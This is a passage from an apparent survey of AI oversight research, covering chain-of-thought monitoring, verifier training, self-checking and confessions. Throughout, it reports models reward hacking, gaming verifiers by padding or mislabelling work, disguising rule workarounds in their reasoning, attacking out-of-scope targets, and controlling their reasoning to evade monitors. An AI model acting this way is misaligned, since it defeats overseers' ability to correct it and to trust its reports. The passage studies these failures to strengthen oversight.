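The main objection to all this work is that a convincing solution may still be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, with no answer key, and against many verifiers it learned to write high-scoring solutions that were mostly wrong. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed this failure, but in the same flawed pilot, contractors didn't become significantly better at judging the results. The gains in human legibility therefore seem to need correct answers as well as a persuasive style.

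Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with answer keys would also write legibly in subjects that have none. They tested only one set of mathematics problems, so this is a guess. Their hope also assumes that the verifier learns to recognise correctness. When they used a different reward, the helpful and sneaky provers developed distinct styles, and a verifier could then score well by recognising the style rather than correctness.

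Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, is a further difficulty when the checker is human. Overseers often have good reason to believe that a capable model is right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a GPT-4 model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which answered about 75% of them correctly, so someone who always agreed with it would score about 75% without checking anything.

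Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but brought no overall advantage. In the second study, participants checked the model's answers by researching them online, and the model also guided one group's research. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. More time to investigate may therefore strengthen a mistaken belief.

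Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On the specialised exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the benefit came from people answering the questions they already knew and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its overseers can.

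Supporters of debate can reply that people judge one small claim instead of the whole solution. That claim is easier to settle, and an opponent has a reason to attack it. Hiding which answer the model favours should also reduce confirmation bias, although overseers can often guess it. Rewinding goes further, because the model never chooses which small questions the person answers.

But both proofs assume that the person answers the small questions correctly. If the procedure is robust, wrong answers to fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions don't change the result. A mistaken belief that experts share, though, could affect far more of the answers, and the protocol would then certify the wrong result.

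## Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its solution, and overseers can read both. Earlier chat models could also write out their reasoning when asked, but training had shaped that text, like their other output, to look helpful and harmless. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the result, so it puts much less pressure on the reasoning to look good.

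*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, compares a model's chain of thought to the activations inside a neural network. Training shapes both only through their effect on the reward. Both can therefore contain things, such as a plan to cheat, that would lower the reward if they appeared in the model's answer.

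On hard tasks, a model may have to write such a plan down. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, computes each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A calculation with too many dependent steps for one pass through the stack must therefore go through the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but they don't have to.

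Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, require long planning. They acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that a model could write down harmless-looking steps while the incriminating ones stay in its activations.

### Readable, faithful and monitorable

Readability is how easily a person or another model can follow the text. Faithfulness is how accurately the text reports what produced the answer, and monitorability is how well an observer can use the text to predict properties of the model's behaviour.

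Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem that it can't solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, an example adapted from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. The model answers 23, and an overseer wants to know whether it used the clue. Here are three chains of thought it could have written:

| Chain of thought | Readable | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
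| A fluent, invented derivation that looks sound and ends in 23 | Yes | No | No |
| The clue's calculation, step by step, in a shorthand that no monitor can decode | No | Yes | No |
| Disjointed fragments in several languages, with no work on the problem and a remark that the answer came by divine inspiration | No | No | Yes |

The third one is nearly incomprehensible and gives a false source for the answer, but a monitor can still tell that the model didn't solve the problem.

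Monitorability also depends on the monitor. If a stronger monitor could decode the shorthand, the second chain of thought would be monitorable too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation in which reasoning traces helped to predict whether an answer was correct, but how much they helped varied substantially with the strength of the reader and how much of the prompt it saw. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate two ingredients of monitorability, legibility and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains), which avoids the need to catch misbehaviour.

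### Experiments with planted clues

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a clue. In Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes it, the model received a multiple-choice question that was too hard for it and a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If the model answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue, but its chain of thought often left this out.

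Several studies in 2025, including one by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, found leading models' reasoning highly unfaithful by tests like this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a clue doesn't prove unfaithfulness, because a model's internal computation may not translate cleanly into a step-by-step account.

Results also vary a lot with the model and the clue. With the Stanford professor clue, *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* scores the reasoning model QwQ 32B at 81.7% and the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B at 43.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention clues more often than other models, but warns that this does not make them highly faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged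 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones, a difference that a single average faithfulness rate would hide.

METR replied in August 2025 that unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. It suspected that Anthropic's clues were too easy, since a model that understands a clue at once has no need to write about it. If the model has to work through the clue, it will probably leave traces in its reasoning.

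METR tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. It kept only the problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and estimated how likely each model was to work out each clue's answer without a chain of thought. One of the harder clues required the model to solve a puzzle written as an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta, then add 4.

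METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Models often failed the original definition even on complex clues, but only three of 21,272 runs plausibly failed the relaxed one when the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning.

A second experiment tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had used a clue. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were ones that models understood immediately and often failed to mention. A model that can't solve a problem will struggle to write a convincing derivation of the right answer.

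This is good evidence that unfaithful reasoning can be useful, but the detection rates may be too high. The honest runs came from problems the models could sometimes solve, and the other runs from problems they couldn't, so o3 may partly have been telling easy problems from hard ones. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt could have made the models mention the clues more often. METR had expert prompters try to get less revealing reasoning from the models, and its results held up against modest attempts.

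False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves misconduct and a monitor with METR's error rates reads 100,000 runs. It would catch about 99 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flag 3.8% of the other 99,900, or about 3,800. Only one flag in 39 would be genuine. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a monitor can still be useful if a flag just makes the model try again, which takes few resources. It would be much less useful if an expert had to investigate each flag.

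### Monitoring reasoning and actions

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways to monitor a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on code: one monitor had access to the model's reasoning, and the other only to its actions. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that when models exploit flaws in a reward, their reasoning often includes explicit phrases like "Let's hack", and that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour with access to the reasoning than from actions alone.

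OpenAI turned such comparisons into a set of evaluations in December 2025, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes and reuses. One model performs a task, and another, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The questions are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** the experimenters change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor says whether the change influenced the answer.
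- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor predicts something measurable about the result, such as whether the code cheats its tests.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

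OpenAI's tests of Astra replicated two results from 2025. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that could see only actions.

A model's actions are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour. They are less useful when a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because deliberate and unintentional poor work look much the same. Reasoning can also show whether a model knew that it was breaking a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and examined a set of runs in which the model was especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra's reasoning considered the limits of the task in all of these runs, but it often attacked targets outside those limits anyway, so it had not simply overlooked them. It also frequently considered that the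 environment might be simulated, so the Institute could not be sure what it would do in a real one.

Reading a model's reasoning may reveal that the model is misleading people, but it helps much less with honest mistakes because it won't reveal a mistaken belief that the model and its overseers share.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide the reasoning while continuing to misbehave. The resulting policy is to hide the chain of thought during reinforcement learning from graders, including the judge models that help set rewards.

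Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding reasoning for its length, style or content may make it less faithful, but they think process rewards could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate. A developer might reasonably accept slightly lower monitorability in return for a large improvement in alignment. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. For instance, if monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

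They also warn that hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all pressure on it. The same weights usually write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to score well with a preference model can change the reasoning too. They make no recommendation on whether developers should show chains of thought to users, because users could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to make the reasoning look safe.

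In May 2026, OpenAI restated its aim of not grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, after discovering that it had accidentally done so for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

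Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Even developers that want to keep reasoning away from graders evidently find it hard to do so reliably.

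### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

A drawback of leaving reasoning alone is that outcome rewards do nothing to keep it readable. In RLHF, nearly all the training pressure comes from human-written text or human judgements. Korbak and colleagues worry that much longer training without this human influence could make reasoning drift away from ordinary language.

R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese, was a mild form of this drift. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. The language reward that it then added is a simple share:

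$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

When English is the target, a chain of thought with 850 English words out of 1,000 gets a language reward of 0.85. If every answer in a group is correct, only the language reward differs, and GRPO's rescaling turns even slight differences into full-sized advantages. For example, in a group of two answers with language rewards of 0.85 and 1.00, the advantages are −1 and +1.

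*DeepSeek-R1* tested how the language reward affected performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistent, whereas without it the language became steadily more mixed. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward and coding scores were slightly lower, so the loss in performance looks small, at least for a model of this size.

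The language reward breaks the rule against grading reasoning, since it scores the chain of thought directly. Counting words is probably much less risky than penalising suspicious thoughts, but it also achieves less. A chain of thought could receive the full language reward and still contain an invented reason for the answer. A monitor that can process both languages may also handle mixed text with little difficulty, so DeepSeek's correction may have improved readability for people far more than monitorability.

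Tandem training would not require a grader to score the text, but it still puts pressure on what the model writes. West and colleagues tested it on worked solutions rather than private reasoning.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's evaluations, a monitor that read only the reasoning and one that saw both reasoning and actions did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra.

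According to OpenAI, most of the decline occurred because Astra writes shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and some are nearly empty. The gap mostly closes when both models reason for longer, but it remains in a few tests. In one set of health questions, for example, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Its final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which helps explain the better results from monitoring actions.

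The wording has also changed in places. When the models worked around the rules of an impossible coding task, Astra's reasoning tended to describe this as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol's was more likely to describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

A separate set of tests measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Low controllability is reassuring, because it suggests that a model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, the company could still publish a post titled OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reported these rates of success:

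| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, OpenAI asked all three models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. The two older models discussed the question anyway. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but its answer was still correct. Its reasoning was readable but contained no information about how the model reached the answer.

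Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold, measured by how long they take a human. This weakens the argument that models must write out their reasoning on dangerous tasks, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so monitoring should still work better on tasks that require written reasoning.

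OpenAI defends the release by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol. When it re-ran 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The drop is encouraging, but Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

### How long the opportunity may last

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's reasoning will very probably no longer serve its current purpose. The controllability figures rose sharply in two successive models, which gives this forecast some support.

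OpenAI's account of the causes makes the trend more worrying. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning. If that is right, monitorability fell even though the developer largely followed the main policy for protecting it. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, and it rose with the model's growing ability to work without written reasoning. Commercial pressure may push in the same direction, because models that can do more with less text are faster and cheaper.

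Changes in architecture could have a larger effect. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, allowing more computation before the model has to produce any text. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the rise in controllability. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were more concerned about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Both men co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

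The case for trying to preserve monitorability is that much of it depends on choices developers can still make. Monitorability mostly recovered when Astra reasoned at greater length, so a developer could regain some of it by paying for longer reasoning, at least in high-risk work, and could reject architectures that hide too much of the reasoning. OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability and to encourage monitorable reasoning without teaching models to conceal things. It has also committed not to accept further declines in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises.

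The opportunity to monitor models' reasoning looks temporary unless developers are willing to make sacrifices to preserve it. Longer reasoning costs money, and a company that gives up a more efficient architecture may fall behind competitors that don't. A shared standard would reduce that disadvantage, but developers would first have to agree on how much monitorability is enough, a question Korbak and colleagues left open.

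OpenAI is therefore also investigating methods that don't rely on the chain of thought, such as monitoring activations or training models to report their own misconduct. For now, a chain of thought that shows no misconduct is stronger evidence of good behaviour when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Developers can identify those tasks by testing the model with reasoning turned off.

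## Models that check their own work

A monitor looks for faults in another model's reasoning, but a model can also look for faults in its own work. This self-verification takes three forms:

- In reflection, a model goes back over an answer within the same chain of thought before giving it.
- In a separate verification pass, the model, or a copy trained for the purpose, grades a finished answer.
- In a self-report, the model describes its own conduct, such as which instructions it failed to follow.

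Self-verification can improve a model's answers without making them easier to oversee. If a model silently corrects half of its mistakes, its users get fewer wrong answers but still can't tell which ones are wrong. A self-check helps with oversight only if it gives people accurate information they can use, such as a grade for training or a warning to the user.

### From prompting to training

Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. When asked to review their work, the models sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used an answer key to decide when the model should stop revising.

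In 2024, Google DeepMind's SCoRe used reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers. The model answers each question twice, and the reward favours second attempts that turn a wrong answer into a right one. An answer key determines the reward, so the method still needs outside feedback, but only during training.

Reflection then appeared in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, although DeepSeek did not reward it directly. The model began to interrupt itself with words like "wait" and try again. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment", and many people thought this behaviour was a large part of why reasoning models work.

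### What reflection changes

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models change their answer after first reaching one. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and used another model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. They counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

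The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a model whose first answer is right can only confirm it or change it to a wrong one. Qwen3-8B scored 84.7% on average when it reasoned to the end and 80.9% when a detector stopped it at its first answer. Continuing to reason therefore removed about a fifth of its errors, or somewhat less if the detector sometimes stopped it too soon. The 90% figure also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches any answer.

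The results on training are less encouraging: it seems to have made the models tested better at solving problems but hardly any better at checking their solutions. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of their first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. Models fine-tuned on solutions that contained successful corrections were no better at fixing a wrong answer than models fine-tuned on solutions that only confirmed a right one.

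A later test, *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), found that reflection did more harm than good. It compared the first full solution in a chain of thought with the ones that followed. Among cases that were not right throughout, later solutions corrected a wrong first answer in 0.9% to 7.1% and changed a right one to a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2%. The second range doesn't measure the risk of losing a right answer, because the total includes wrong first answers and excludes right ones that stayed right.

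The two studies' results conflict even for the same model on the same exam. On AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, while Kang and colleagues found that stopping it early reduced its score by 5.8 points. The teams divided the chain of thought differently, which may explain the conflict. The early-stopping test seems to measure the overall effect better because it compares final scores directly.

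Jiang and colleagues also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error. During its first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it made a fake correction 64.2% of the time, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic, and left the error alone 31.1% of the time. An overseer who saw the reworded text might easily believe the model had fixed the problem.

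d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy instead of repeated answers. They examined over a million chains of thought, mostly from small models that they were training with GRPO, and found such changes in about 6.3%. On the MATH-500 problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 14.4% of the time when it changed strategy and 32.7% when it didn't. Models may simply change course more often on hard problems, but among attempts at the same problem, those with a change were still about 8 points less likely to be right. The detector looked for explicit cues such as "wait", so it could have missed changes that the model didn't announce.

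Asking for a second attempt worked better. When the researchers gave the small model each question again and told it to reconsider, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, so it helped because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 70% of the time would lose about 9 percentage points. A stronger model would probably have better rates, but the calculation shows why asking a model to think again can lower its score.

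For these models, reflection improves performance modestly at best and offers little oversight. A check that nearly always confirms the answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, so a chain of thought full of such checks can look more reassuring than it is. Models can sometimes find errors when that is their whole task. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model had to find the one mistake planted in a chain of arithmetic or in the steps of solving an equation, and it sometimes identified the exact step. This gives some reason to separate checking from solving.

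### A verifier, a check on the verifier, and honest self-grading

OpenAI did not explain how it graded proofs when training the model behind its olympiad result, but DeepSeek published a complete method in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noted in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often called incorrect proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious.

The first part of the method is a verifier, a model that reads a proof, describes any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If a mathematician gives a proof score $s$ and the verifier gives it $s'$, the verifier's reward is

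$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing faults to justify it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians again supplied the first labels. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that invented faults lowered the reward. The average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores remained as accurate as before. Those grades also came from the meta-verifier, so a mathematician might see a smaller improvement.

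The generator, the model that writes the proofs, then trains against the verifier. At first it was a poor judge of its own work, often claiming a proof was correct when the verifier could easily find faults. The team therefore made it write an assessment after each proof, with a score on the same scale, and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the assessment. An output in the wrong format earns nothing. If the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

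| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed and a much larger one for a correct proof, so it gains most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

The formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, which encourages honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose a proof contains a fatal error that the verifier misses. The generator can earn up to 1.00 if it claims full marks, but only 0.76 if it admits the error and scores itself 0.

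As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues found a way to label them automatically:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
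4. If no reported fault survives, the proof scores 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

This procedure replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

### How well DeepSeekMath-V2 performed

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times, or 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs in light of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the final proofs:

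| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

Both olympiad scores were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 was higher than the best human score of 90. These scores are strong evidence that a learned verifier can provide a useful reward for prose proofs. In the prover–verifier experiments described earlier, a prover rewarded only for a verifier's score eventually produced convincing but wrong solutions. DeepSeek avoided this, at least on these problems, perhaps because it kept retraining the verifier and used a large model as the verifier.

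Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and that the generator typically identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. A mathematician could therefore use the model's verdict to decide which proofs to read first. But the model failed to fully solve only four problems across the three competitions, which is far too few to estimate how often it would approve a false proof.

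### Checking steps without an answer key

DeepSeek used mathematicians to start the process, but in *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers for individual steps without human labels or an answer key. One model wrote solutions to 8,000 mathematics problems, and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. The researchers then used these labels to train a 14-billion-parameter model to check solutions.

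They tested the new verifier on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions. The verifier, trained on the majority verdict of 16 checks, scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 after training on single checks and 66.4 when Qwen3-32B could see the right answer while labelling. Seeing the answer helped less than taking a majority because the labelling model tended to mark bad steps as right when the solution reached the correct result, and good steps as wrong when it didn't. On 788 steps that the team labelled by hand, the majority verdict matched the team's labels 89% of the time and a single check 76%.

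The trained verifier also worked as a source of rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with rewards from a version that explained its verdicts, compared with 43.9% when trained with rewards from an answer key. But a verifier that scores higher on a benchmark does not always provide better rewards. A version without explanations did better on ProcessBench (67.5 to 65.7), but the model trained with its rewards averaged 44.1%.

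Training also exposed three ways to cheat the verifier. Without strict format rules, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier gave full marks for that problem. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the model padded its solutions with trivial steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues fixed these faults by changing the format rules and the reward. However, they could recognise the faults because mathematics benchmarks showed when real accuracy had fallen, and they did not test the method outside mathematics. Using the majority answer directly as the reward, without training a verifier, failed after 150 training steps.

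### When the checker shares the mistakes

The value of a self-check depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the solver. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 360 of the 400 right ones and 120 of the 600 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

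Now suppose the verifier makes the same mistake that produced 450 of the 600 wrong answers, and always accepts those 450. It still accepts 20% of the other 150, or 30, so it accepts 480 wrong answers in total (80%). Only about 43% of the accepted answers are then right, barely more than the 40% without any check.

Running the verifier several times makes the contrast sharper. If an answer must pass three checks, and chance errors are independent from one check to the next, the results are:

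| | No shared mistakes | Three quarters of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted by one check | 20% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are right, one check | 75% | 43% |
| Accepted answers that are right, three checks | 98% | 39% |

When checks share the same mistakes, adding more makes the result worse, because they reject more right answers by chance but never reject the 450 wrong ones that the verifier always misjudges. Similarly, if each of DeepSeek's 64 analyses had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, all 64 would miss it in about one in 850 proofs. But if the model cannot recognize the flaw, all 64 will miss it every time.

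In DeepSeek's set-up, the generator and verifier could easily share mistakes. The generator starts training as a copy of the verifier, the next verifier inherits from both, and one model did both jobs in the competition tests. The mathematicians' grades suggest that this caused few errors on competition problems, where a model can learn plenty of sound mathematics from textbooks and past solutions. Research questions may lack such material, so shared mistakes could be a bigger problem there.

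Having a different company's model check the work should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that trend continues, developers will find it harder to get an independent check at the point when people can no longer judge the work themselves.

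### Checking against written rules

A model can also check its planned answer against a standard that people wrote. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains reasoning models to do this for safety. The model learns the text of the company's safety rules and reasons about which ones apply before it answers. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules grades the answers.

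Written rules give the model an external standard to check its work against, and people can read and correct them. A rule against helping someone build a weapon doesn't depend on what the model believes. But the model still has to recognise that a request falls under the rule, and it may misread the request or its own draft. The main benefit for an outside reader is that the model's reasoning may show which rule it applied, if that reasoning remains monitorable. Otherwise, deliberative alignment mostly improves the model's conduct and produces no separate verdict for an overseer to use.

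### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to report whether its answer followed instructions. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertain judgements. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model can cheat on a task, admit it and receive both rewards.

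OpenAI researchers, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report its own faults without losing what it gained, which removes the usual reason to hide them.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence and labelled the other sentences the same way, presumably to satisfy a grader that wouldn't count. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

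OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in half of all cases, it hid or overlooked 8.8% of its violations, but if it did so in only one case in ten, the figure rises to 44%.

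A second experiment tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. OpenAI used a weak model to reward both the answers and the confessions. As the model learned to exploit the weak judge, its answers got worse by the standard of a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge. The result is promising because the training needed no reliable labels for which rules the model had broken. But the training run was small, and OpenAI does not claim the result would hold at scale.

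Confessions are closer to oversight than reflection is, since they give an outsider a specific claim to investigate. They also worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, so they might remain useful if reasoning becomes harder to monitor. But a confession doesn't prevent the misconduct, and it depends on what the model detects. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't recognise its mistake. That is reassuring about deception but doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes, because a model that misunderstands why an experiment is flawed can honestly report that it followed every instruction.

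### What an independent check adds

A developer who relies on a self-check may not notice that it has failed. In the example with 1,000 answers, the good verifier accepts 48% and the one with shared mistakes accepts 84%. Someone who saw only those figures would probably think the second generator was better. More checks by the same verifier wouldn't correct that impression.

A small number of outside judgements would show how far the verifier can be trusted. If an expert examined 50 of the accepted answers, about 12 or 13 would be wrong with the good verifier and about 29 with the other. Where a suitable program exists, it can do the expert's job, for example by checking formal versions of some of the proofs.

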